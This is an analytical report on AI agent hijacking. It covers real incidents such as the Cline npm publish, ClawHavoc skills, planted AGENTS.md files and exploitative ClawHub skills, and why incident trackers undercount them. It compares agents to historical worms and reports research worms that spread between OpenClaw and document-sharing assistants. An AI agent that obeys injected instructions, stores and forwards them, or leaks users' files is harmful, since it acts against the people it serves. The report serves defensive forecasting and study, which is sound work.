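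Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, which is not malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, an upper limit on the number of people affected because automated systems also download packages.

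The likely hijacking happened earlier, to a different agent, which Cline had used to sort issue reports about its software. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the stolen token to that agent's workflow, which Cline had removed without revoking the token. The researcher Adnan Khan had described how prompt injection against the agent could lead to such a theft. If the thief used that route, one hijacked agent led to thousands of unwanted installations, and a tracker could reasonably record either one hijacking or 4,000 affected downloads.

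ClawHavoc targeted people who extend OpenClaw with "skills", packages of instructions and code from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. Most posed as useful tools that required users to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The first uploads appeared between 27 and 29 January, and Koi finished its audit on 1 or 2 February, according to Secure Blink.

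Two weeks later Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had grown by a factor of 2.4 while the marketplace had grown by a factor of 3.7, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to 7.7%. Koi counted skills rather than victims, and a malicious skill does no harm unless someone installs it.

ClawHavoc hijacked agents only if agents, rather than their users, ran the malware. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes attackers tricking users into running it, which makes it an ordinary malware campaign that exploited interest in agents. Unit 42 describes skills from the same period that contained instructions for the agent itself to run the program, and any agent that followed them was hijacked.

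Between February and May, Unit 42 found clearer attempts to redirect agents, in five malicious skills that had got past ClawHub's automatic screening. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to recommend about 60 products through links that paid the skill's publisher, who could change the list at any time. Another had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. Neither skill needed conventional malware, so an antivirus program would have had little to detect. Unit 42 did not report how many people lost money.

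SANDWORM_MODE was malware in npm packages whose names resembled those of popular packages, including Claude Code's (Raj, 2026, *SANDWORM_MODE*). It stole developers' credentials and used them to spread through their npm and GitHub accounts. It also stole API keys for nine model providers and connected AI assistants on the infected machines to tools the attackers controlled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. This gave the attackers a way to hijack those assistants later, but changing an agent's settings becomes a hijacking only when the agent acts on the new settings. The campaign was small, with 19 packages compared to roughly 800 in Shai-Hulud, a similar campaign in late 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM*.

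### A planted file and a borrowed model

*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by Forever Security in October, describes the clearest hijacking of a user's agent. One customer's coding agent started in the Downloads folder, followed a malicious AGENTS.md file there (an instruction file that such agents load at startup), and tried to install a package known to contain malware. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there, but the company showed that a website could have put it there without the user's approval.

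This case is on the border of the definition of hijacking, because the agent obeyed the outsider's text but the harmful action failed.

Forever Security reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code, so the weakness is not limited to one product. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md files only in September, and does so when a project has no instruction file of Claude Code's own type. Cornelißen adds that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, which makes its report partly an advertisement. The company says about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This figure is a share of companies rather than agents, and it may include companies where only one employee does so.

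The attackers built the cryptomining agent that Symantec described in October, rather than hijacking a user's agent. They ran it on models that strangers had left open to the internet, so the models' owners would have paid for the computing (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking into computers and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

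Symantec captured these instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The honeypot did not run the attackers' tools, so it recorded what the attackers planned, not what they achieved. It received more than 127,000 requests, but that figure covers all outside traffic, not just this agent's attacks.

Two cases from the summer also involved attacks on AI infrastructure. In June, Sysdig observed someone using an exposed model server to direct automated break-ins. Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a compromised gateway to Amazon's AI services that later contacted cryptomining servers.

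Researchers have also hijacked agents inside real companies. In August, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported on a study of llms.txt files, which websites use to give guidance to AI systems. On 120 domains, these files referred to names that nobody had claimed, so a criminal could have registered them. Agents in corporate networks then installed suspicious code. Some of these agents belonged to Fortune 500 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*.

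The known cases are a biased sample. Cline, ClawHavoc and SANDWORM_MODE all left evidence in public registries or marketplaces, where any security company can look for it. None of the five attacks in the table began with an email, even though attackers can use email to reach the agents they want directly. Investigators cannot scan other people's mailboxes, so the small number of recorded email hijackings is weak evidence that they are rare.

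### What the trackers count

Five well-known trackers collect AI incidents or attacks, each with its own rules for what to include.

| Tracker | What it includes | Problem for counting hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did | Covers every kind of AI harm, from car crashes to deepfakes |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News stories about harm from AI, or events that could plausibly lead to it | Follows press coverage |
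| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries from the AI Incident Database, sorted by type of risk and harm | Adds categories, not independent cases |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies | Mixes real attacks with researchers' exercises |
| OWASP's round-ups | Notable incidents and exploits involving generative AI | Mixes incidents with newly disclosed flaws |

The llms.txt study did no known damage, so the AI Incident Database could include it only as a near miss and the OECD monitor only as a hazard. ATLAS or an OWASP round-up could easily include it, since both accept demonstrations. The cryptomining agent could qualify for all five, although it didn't hijack anyone's agent.

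None of these rules depends on whether an outsider made an agent act against its user, so a forecaster who wants a count of hijackings has to read the entries and sort them by hand. Adding up the trackers' totals would be worse than using a single tracker's total, because the same event can appear in several trackers.

Existing categories can also hide an agent's role. Anthropic classified 13,873 observations of malicious activity using ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attackers' methods. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue had none for an AI system directing an attack without human intervention. Records of hijacked agents probably have a similar gap. If a hijacked agent sends out a private file, an investigator can correctly record data theft without recording that an agent did it.

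### Sorting the "promptware" cases

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, provide a list short enough to sort by hand. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. getting the instruction into the model's input
2. overcoming the model's restrictions
3. exploring what the agent can reach
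4. persisting between sessions
5. receiving new commands from the attacker
6. spreading to other agents, applications or systems
7. achieving the attacker's goal

Brodt and colleagues analyse 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Attacks covered four or more stages in none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. They conclude that attacks have become more complex and that defenders should protect against every stage, not only the first.

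The list is much weaker as evidence about crime. Researchers or security companies produced all 21 of the recent cases, and one researcher, Johann Rehberger, produced six. Eight of the 21 date from August 2025, the month of the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. Researchers often save findings for these events, so the dates may reflect the conference calendar more than attackers' activity. The cases do show that weaknesses existed in widely used products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's assistants.

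Eight of the 21 cases also included spread, which Brodt and colleagues call lateral movement. Three of them abused permissions the agent already had, for example to start another application on the same device. One moved between a user's applications, one passed through a chain of connected work tools, and one planted a backdoor in software that other people might install. Only two copied themselves towards new victims, so counting all eight as self-spreading attacks would overstate the number by a factor of four.

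One case in the full list involved a substantial financial loss. In November 2024, someone got an agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, on the 482nd attempt. Freysa was a public game whose operators had invited people to try this, and the winner messaged the agent directly, so it was not a crime against an unsuspecting user.

Brodt and colleagues give the theft of about 55 ether, worth about $100,000, from the trading agent aixbt in March 2025 as an example of the financial harm promptware can do. The headline of one news report they cite attributes the theft to a hacker who gained access to the agent's dashboard. Such an attack can still be a hijacking, but it isn't evidence that hostile content the agent read caused the loss.

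### Why hijackings go unrecorded

To confirm a hijacking, an investigator must know what the agent read, what it did next and what its user had asked for. Many logs record only what the agent did. In the example of the stolen tax documents, the mail server would record an ordinary message from the user's account. Even if the agent's own log recorded that it opened the stranger's email, someone would have to keep that log and think to check it.

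In the AGENTS.md case, Forever Security's researchers could trace the package's installation to the planted file because their software was monitoring the session. Without that record, an investigator might have found only a malicious package on a developer's computer and assumed the developer had installed it by mistake.

Malicious actions are especially hard to spot when they look like the user's own. Unit 42 notes that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, so its requests reach the service with a valid login. A biased recommendation is harder still to notice, because the user may follow it without ever learning that the publisher earned a commission.

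Some victims don't know that a stranger has access to their agent. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reproduces a report from the SANS Internet Storm Center about another honeypot that imitated a model service. An outsider added the honeypot to a network offering "free" access to models, and someone's coding agent connected to it. The honeypot received the session's history, output from the user's files and a list of the agent's tools. It sent the agent no instructions, but a malicious operator could have. The case became public only because a researcher ran the server.

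Companies also have reasons not to disclose attacks. Disclosure can alarm customers, invite lawsuits and reveal how a system works, and the law requires it only in some cases. Security companies usually withhold their customers' identities, as Forever Security did, so it is harder for trackers to tell whether two reports describe the same incident.

Flaw databases also leave out many weaknesses. A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product so that users can tell whether they need to fix it. A company that fixes a hosted service for all its customers at once has less need for a CVE number. Brodt and colleagues give CVE numbers for only three of their 21 recent cases, though others may have them. OSV's entry for the altered Cline package has a GitHub advisory number but lists no CVE number as an alias.

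In the AGENTS.md case, Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents follow such files by design. If the companies agree, the weakness would not get a CVE number, so a count of CVEs would miss some of the weaknesses that are hardest to remove.

### When better reporting looks like more attacks

The number of recorded hijackings depends on the share that people detect and disclose:

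**recorded hijackings = actual hijackings × share that reaches the record**

Suppose there are 1,000 hijackings in a year. The victim has usable logs in 30% of them, somebody investigates 20% of those, half of the investigations correctly identify the hijacking, and victims disclose 10% of the identified cases. The record contains three cases (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1). If there are another 1,000 hijackings the next year, but the share with usable logs rises to 60% and the share disclosed rises to 20%, the record contains 12 cases, four times as many as the year before.

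With the same improvement in reporting, recorded hijackings would double even if actual hijackings fell by half. These percentages are invented, but the share of hijackings that gets recorded is probably changing. Companies now sell software that monitors agents, researchers run honeypots that imitate AI services, and ClawHub screens its skills, all of which uncover more cases. Reporting could also decline, for example if journalists lose interest in routine hijackings or attackers get better at hiding them.

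Comparing two trackers could give a rough estimate of how many cases both have missed. If one tracker lists 40 hijackings, another lists 30, and 12 appear in both, the second includes 30% of the cases in the first. If it also includes 30% of all cases, the total is about 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12). Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

The method assumes that the two trackers find cases independently, but few trackers do. The MIT tracker takes its entries from the AI Incident Database, so comparing those two would suggest that almost nothing was missing. Comparing trackers that rely on the same news stories would understate the number of missing cases too, but by less. The result is best treated as a minimum, because it would also leave out hijackings that no victim noticed, which neither tracker could find.

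### What growth rates fit the records

The promptware list grew from 12 cases in 2024 to 17 in 2025, a factor of 1.4. If the cases were independent and researchers had looked equally hard in both years, the 95% range for the underlying growth factor would be about 0.6 to 3.3. Because the list counts notable demonstrations, its growth is weak evidence of how fast crime is growing.

Criminal hijackings are even harder to measure. The promptware list has none for 2025. For 2026, at least some evidence suggests that criminals redirected agents in up to four cases: Cline's sorting agent, the two ClawHub skills that exploited agents for profit, and the AGENTS.md file. Even if investigators had searched equally well in both years, a rise from zero to four would be compatible with a true rate that fell by a third. Because the first year has no cases, the data put no upper limit on growth. Changes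 in reporting widen the range further.

What a tracker counts can matter more than the trend. ClawHavoc is one campaign but 335 malicious skills. In a count of skills, a year with one such campaign would look far worse than a year with ten targeted thefts, even if the thefts did more damage.

The records therefore cannot narrow the range that other evidence suggests. If the number of users multiplies by 1.5 to 2 each year and the amount of malicious web text by 1.5 to 3, hijackings would multiply by about 2 to 6 a year, assuming each agent reads as much as before and the same share of attacks succeeds. The few recorded cases fit that range, but they also fit no growth or a tenfold rise.

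A modest number of confirmed cases would be much more informative. If reporting stayed constant and cases were independent, a tracker that recorded about 25 hijackings in an average year would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 50 the next year. The tracker would need to use the same definition of hijacking throughout, count campaigns separately from victims, and separate researchers' demonstrations from attacks on real users.

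## How computer worms and email malware spread and declined

Public records contain too few hijackings of AI agents to show how fast an attack could spread among them, but there is much better data on earlier malware. In 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, and in 2003 Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Such outbreaks later became rare, probably because software makers began protecting users by default and criminals found quieter ways to make money.

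In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues call malware a worm if it spreads by itself and a virus if it needs a person to do something, such as open an attachment. Worms can spread much faster because they don't have to wait for a person to act.

### How a random worm grows

Code Red attacked web servers that ran unpatched Microsoft software. Each infected server tried internet addresses at random and infected any vulnerable server it found. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) modelled this process with an equation that biologists use for epidemics.

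Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let β be the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost all the others are still healthy. Later, a share *i* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only β(1 − *i*) new ones per hour. Multiplying by the share of machines doing the infecting gives the growth rate:

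**di/dt = βi(1 − i)**

The solution is the logistic curve, in which *T* is the time when the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines:

**i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − T)))**

While *i* is small, infections grow exponentially and double every (ln 2)/β hours. Growth is fastest when *i* reaches 50%, then slows because the worm keeps finding machines it has already infected. It takes about 9.2/β hours for *i* to rise from 1% to 99%.

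Most of an outbreak's duration can pass before it looks serious. At an infection rate (β) of 1.8 per hour, a worm that starts on one machine takes about five hours to infect 10,000. If 360,000 machines are vulnerable, it infects 90% of them about three hours later.

### Code Red and Slammer

*Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) tracked the Code Red worm by recording the traffic that infected machines sent to addresses where no machine existed. The researchers counted 359,104 infected machines on 19 July 2001. A logistic curve with a growth rate (β) of 1.6 per hour fitted most of the outbreak. That curve implies a peak of about 2,400 new infections a minute. The researchers measured just over 2,000, although they lost some data around the peak. Staniford and colleagues used traffic at a different site and estimated β at 1.8. By either estimate, the worm had infected most of the available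 servers before it stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed.

The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,104 | At least 75,000 |
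| Addresses tried by each infected machine | About 11 a second | About 4,000 a second |
| β | 1.6 to 1.8 an hour | About 4.9 a minute |
| Doubling time | 23 to 26 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
| Time to infect most vulnerable machines | Under 14 hours | Under 10 minutes |
| Time since the patch came out | 23 days | About 6 months |

Slammer was faster because it fitted into a single packet of data and didn't wait for replies. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one random try in 57,000 would find a victim. An infected machine making 4,000 tries a second would find one about every 14 seconds, which implies that the number of infected machines doubled about every 10 seconds. The measured doubling time was slightly shorter, probably because more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable.

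The logistic curve stopped fitting Slammer's spread after a few minutes because the worm's own traffic overloaded the networks it was using. If it had followed the curve, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of vulnerable machines in under three minutes. Many network operators were blocking the worm within an hour. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), this relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine.

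### The reproduction number and cluster size

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other machines that each infected machine infects. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in a simple model, R equals the infection rate, β, multiplied by the average time a machine stays infected. An outbreak can keep growing only if R is above 1.

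To bring R below 1, owners would have had to disinfect and protect their machines within an average of about 37 minutes of infection for Code Red (60 ÷ 1.6) and about 12 seconds for Slammer. The Slammer studies give 37 minutes as Code Red's doubling time, but this seems to be the time one machine took to infect one other. The number of infected machines doubled sooner because new victims also began infecting others.

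When R is below 1, the worm can still spread a little. One infection from outside leads to R further infections on average, those lead to R², and so on. The average size of the whole cluster is therefore

**1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)**

The average cluster has 2 cases at an R of 0.5 and 10 at an R of 0.9, so if strangers' messages directly hijacked 1,000 agents, the total would be 2,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Small changes in R matter most near the threshold of 1. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.15 adds only about 6%.

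Most clusters are much smaller than the average. If the number of infections each case causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean (R) of 0.9, 41% of first cases infect nobody, and a few large clusters bring the average up to 10 cases. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) uses the sizes of such clusters to estimate R for human diseases. The same approach could work for malware. For example, an average cluster of four cases would imply an R of 0.75.

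A single value of R doesn't fully describe how a worm spreads, even in a laboratory. Chernikova and colleagues released the WannaCry worm 15 times on a closed network of 51 virtual machines, all running a vulnerable version of Windows. It infected only 14% to 29% of the machines that appeared in each run's traffic. The worm also paused on infected machines for irregular periods, and a model that allowed for these pauses fitted the results better than the usual epidemic models.

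### Email malware that people had to open

Melissa, which appeared in March 1999, spread in a Word document. When someone opened the document, a macro (a small program inside it) emailed it to the first 50 contacts in their address book. ILOVEYOU, which appeared in May 2000, was disguised as a love letter and sent itself to every contact.

Email viruses can keep spreading even if most recipients ignore them. If each infected computer sends 50 messages, R is above 1 when more than one message in 50 infects a new computer. How fast a virus spreads depends on people's habits, so Zou, Towsley and Gong built their model in *Email Virus Propagation Modeling and Analysis* around how often people check their email and how likely they are to open an attachment.

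Emotet, which appeared in 2014, relied on similar mistakes but had a different purpose. It initially stole banking details, and its operators later sold other criminals access to infected computers. It could send its messages as replies within stolen email conversations, so they seemed to come from someone the recipient knew. Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021, but it was back by the end of the year.

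Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, mapped the network that an email virus would spread through. They collected address books at a large university and limited the analysis to the 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days. Only about a quarter had an address book, and the average user had 3.4 contacts within the university. If every recipient opened the virus and nobody had protection, a large outbreak would reach about 54% of users.

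The study also found that protecting the 10% of users with the largest address books almost eliminated the largest possible outbreak, while protecting users at random, which is roughly what antivirus software did, reduced it only slowly as more users were protected. People with large address books also tended to be in many other people's, so they were more likely to receive a virus and could pass it to more people.

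*Email Worm Modeling and Defense* notes that the map left out mailing lists, which can add many connections, and that most email worms also collected addresses from elsewhere on the computer. Balthrop and colleagues found that in a network based on who had recently exchanged email, defenders would have had to protect about 87% of the best-connected users to prevent an epidemic. A virus writer could therefore defeat the 10% strategy by taking addresses from old messages instead of the address book.

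### Why hubs help weak viruses survive

Highly connected users, or hubs, can keep a virus spreading even when the average user has too few contacts to sustain it. In a group of 1,000 people, 990 might have four contacts each and ten might have 400 each, for an average of about eight. If a virus infects 1% of the contacts it reaches, R appears to be 0.08. But half of all connections lead to one of the ten hubs, so the average newly infected person has about 200 contacts, and R is actually about 2.

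Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied an extreme version of this. In a scale-free network, most members have few connections, but some have an enormous number. In their model, computers can recover and then catch the virus again. They found that a very large network of this kind has no threshold, so even a virus that spreads very weakly can persist.

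Such a virus stays rare, though. Suppose computers have six connections on average, and an infected computer recovers at ten times the rate at which it passes the virus along each connection. If every computer had exactly six connections, R would be about 0.6 and the virus would die out. In the scale-free model, it persists on about 7% of computers. Halving the infection rate cuts that to about 0.25%.

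Real email networks may not be this extreme. Newman and colleagues found that large address books were too rare at the university for the network to be scale-free, although *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* (Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt, 2002) found a scale-free pattern in email traffic. *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani) showed that the usual threshold returns if nodes with very many connections are rare enough. Hubs still lower the threshold in such networks, so the average number of contacts is a poor guide to whether a virus will spread.

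### WannaCry and the patch that people had not installed

WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries in May 2017. England's health service was among the victims. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that NHS Digital, which ran the service's central IT, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch their systems, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 hospital and other care trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

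Every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so old computers were not the main problem. Properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even without the patch. The worm did not spread through the NHS email system.

WannaCry locked 34 health trusts out of devices, and another 46 reported disruption without being infected. A count of infected trusts would therefore miss more than half of those affected. Some of the 46 had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

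The WannaCry outbreak could easily have been larger. On the first evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch", a web address that made the worm stop if it got a response. The total of 200,000 infected computers partly reflects how soon someone found that switch, so it is a poor estimate of how many the worm could have reached.

### What ended each wave

| | Worms that scan for victims | Email malware that needs a person |
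|---|---|---|
| Early example | Experimental worms at Xerox, 1982 | Concept, a Word macro virus, 1995 |
| First mass event | Morris worm, 1988 | Melissa, 1999 |
| Later mass events | Code Red, 2001; Slammer, 2003; Conficker, 2008; WannaCry, 2017 | ILOVEYOU, 2000; Emotet, from 2014 |
| Changes that probably reduced it | Firewalls on by default, automatic updates | Mail filtering, blocked macros, police action |

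The first mass event came six years after the early example of a worm and four years after the early example of email malware. Two cases are too few to predict the delay for agents. The first mass event also didn't start a steady series. Robert Morris released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988, and it brought computers across the United States to a halt, but other worms spread only to a limited extent over the next 12 years.

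Firewalls reduce R by keeping worms from reaching vulnerable machines. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004. Suppose a worm like Code Red has a β of 1.6 per hour and machines stay infected for a day, so R is about 38. If firewalls hide nine in ten vulnerable machines, R falls to 3.8, and the worm still spreads. It also spreads if owners patch three-quarters of the vulnerable machines but have no firewalls, because R is then 9.6. If firewalls hide nine in ten and owners patch three-quarters of the rest, R falls to 0.96, and the worm dies out.

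Automatic updates matter because many people don't install patches until an attack affects them. After the first Code Red outbreak, Moore and colleagues tested random samples of the machines it had infected. Despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August, just 32% had the patch by then. The share rose to 64% only after the worm started spreading again.

WannaCry is good evidence that these two defaults mattered. The health service organisations it infected lacked the patch, and their firewalls didn't block it. But the defaults didn't end worms. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008, although Microsoft had released a patch the month before. It could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders, which let it get around a firewall at the edge of a company's network.

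The decline of email malware is harder to explain. Mail filters remove messages that match known malware, but they often miss a new virus in its first minutes or hours, as Staniford and colleagues noted in 2002. Emotet thrived long after such filters had become standard. In 2022 Microsoft closed off a major route for malware when it began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet, but criminals still had a reason to send malware and switched to other file types.

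Profit probably explains why later attackers wanted less attention. Slammer carried no code to steal or destroy anything, and its traffic made it obvious across the internet within minutes. A criminal who sells access to hacked computers earns more if the owners notice nothing. In their Slammer article, Moore and colleagues warned that a worm could infect everything it could reach and then stop, leaving tens of thousands of compromised machines that investigators might never identify. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be a shift to infections that few people noticed.

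### What carries over to agents

Hijacked agents resemble email malware more than Code Red. Few agents accept instructions from any machine that contacts them, so random scanning would rarely work. A mailbox holds a list of real contacts, and messages from a known sender can pass through firewalls and filters. Nimda, a 2001 worm that spread by both email and scanning, used email to reach many machines behind firewalls.

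Agents remove one of the delays that slowed email viruses. Melissa spread only when somebody opened an infected document, whereas an agent that monitors a mailbox can read a hostile message within seconds, at any hour. An attack that spread through such agents could move faster than Melissa but slower than Slammer, so people might have minutes rather than days to respond.

Lower success rates would slow the spread of an attack among AI agents. Code Red's attack worked on almost any unpatched server it reached, while a ready-made hostile instruction succeeds perhaps 0.1% to 3% of the time against recent models. Whether each hijacked agent would hijack more than one other on average (R above 1) also depends on how many other agents it can reach.

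A hijacked agent may also stay infectious only briefly. If the hostile instruction exists only in the current session, it disappears when the session ends. Code Red similarly stayed in a server's memory, so a restart removed it. But the server remained vulnerable, and on 19 July the worm was so active that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. An agent that opens the same mailbox every morning could likewise read the hostile message again.

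Vendors can respond much faster than they could in 2001 because they can update a hosted agent for all customers at once. This doesn't help people who run agents such as OpenClaw themselves. People may also not know what software they are running. Moore and colleagues noticed that the number of machines infected with Code Red rose sharply around 8 am local time and fell in the evening. They suspected that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

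Throttling, an old defence which Balthrop and colleagues proposed, suits AI agents well. It limits how many new machines a computer can contact in a given time. Nimda tried about 400 new web servers a second, while normal use rarely involved more than one a second. A limit of one per second would have slowed the worm by a factor of 400, stretching a day's spread to more than a year. An AI office assistant rarely needs to email dozens of strangers in a minute, so a similar limit would barely affect most users. It would work less well if many agents had no limit, or if the attack spread through ordinary replies to existing contacts.

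Protecting hubs is a less certain strategy. A company could put its strictest controls on agents that handle shared inboxes or customer support, since those exchange messages with the most people. But the difference between 10% and 87% in the two email networks shows that which agents are best to protect depends on the route an attack takes, and defenders may not know the route in advance.

### Why famous outbreaks mislead

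Most malware never causes a major outbreak. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined 814 viruses that the magazine *Virus Bulletin* recorded between 1996 and 2000. Many disappeared within two months, and only a small percentage caused a significant outbreak. Those that lasted longer typically survived 6 to 14 months, although antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. A forecaster who studied only Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry would conclude that nearly every worm has an R far above 1.

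The largest totals can also be too high. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million internet addresses spreading Code Red, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could appear in the count many times. Investigators could overcount hijacked agents in the same way if they counted sessions, since one agent can start hundreds.

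Code Red shows that fixing one programming error can turn a failed worm into a mass outbreak. An earlier version, which attacked the same flaw in the same servers, appeared on 12 July 2001. Because of the error, every copy tried the same sequence of addresses, so new copies mostly retried addresses that others had already tried, and the worm infected few machines. A week later, someone released a version with the error fixed, and it infected 359,000 machines.

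## Whether a hijacking can spread from agent to agent

Researchers have built attacks that spread from one AI agent to the next without further help from the attacker, and in some tests these attacks reached nearly every agent. No one has publicly confirmed such an outbreak among agents in everyday use. Whether one could happen depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of other agents that each hijacked agent goes on to hijack. The largest gap in the evidence is how often deployed agents read what other agents write.

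The best-known early demonstration is Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented in 2024. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that each assistant that processed the hostile message leaked data and forwarded the instructions to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi also designed a filter that caught every copy in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages, or one or two a day in a mailbox that receives 100. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assistants were simplified and that an infection ended once an assistant stopped retrieving the hostile email. Experiments in 2026 used more realistic agents and reached conflicting conclusions.

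### A worm among OpenClaw agents

Zhang and colleagues tested a worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the self-hosted assistant. The agents ran on one computer and exchanged messages through a simulated chat channel. A trial counted as a success only if an uninfected agent stored the worm's instructions, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and passed the worm on during a routine conversation. The researchers ran 50 trials for every combination of five models, three routes of infection and three harmful actions, for a total of 2,250.

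The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Malicious add-ons worked in 82% of trials, direct messages in 55% and web pages in 51%.

These rates are far higher than the 0.1% to 3% success rates of ready-made attacks against recent commercial models. One reason is that none of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another is that an infected agent could make three attempts, each a conversation of up to eight turns. On the first attempt alone, the worm succeeded in 22% of trials with Kimi-K2.5 and 62% with Minimax-M2.5.

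The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, where a hop is a transfer from one agent to the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Direct-message chains were shortest because each model reworded the instructions, which grew vaguer with every copy. The add-on chains nearly reached the five-hop limit, so the test does not show how far they would have gone without it.

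Warnings in the agents' instructions helped only partly. With four of the models, the warnings cut the success rate from 65% to between 55% and 37%, depending on how specific they were. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the harmful action, but the agent still stored the worm and passed it on. A sandbox, an isolated environment that discards an agent's changes when the session ends, stopped the worm completely because the worm could no longer save itself.

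Few owners seem to use a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub and could read 82. None turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may differ from those who don't. Even if 19% of all deployments used a sandbox, a random sample of 14 would include none that did about one time in 20 (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05).

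The weakness extends beyond OpenClaw. An adapted worm succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed assistant that scans add-ons before installing them.

### Spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes how a hijacking can spread among assistants that never communicate with one another. Each assistant worked for one person, and the people exchanged reports, code and other files. An assistant that read a hostile file could keep the file's instructions in memory and reproduce them in the next file it wrote.

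The researchers simulated three groups of 30 people and assistants, each starting with three hostile files. The attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77 to 97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 90 to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The longest chain had eight hops. Nearly all infected assistants also sent at least one document to the attacker's server, so they count as hijacked.

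The number of infected assistants grew by about one every two time steps, instead of doubling at regular intervals as Code Red did. In a set of smaller groups, assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time when they read an infected file, and those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so every time. But an assistant could read such a file only when its user asked it to, so the pace of human work limited the spread.

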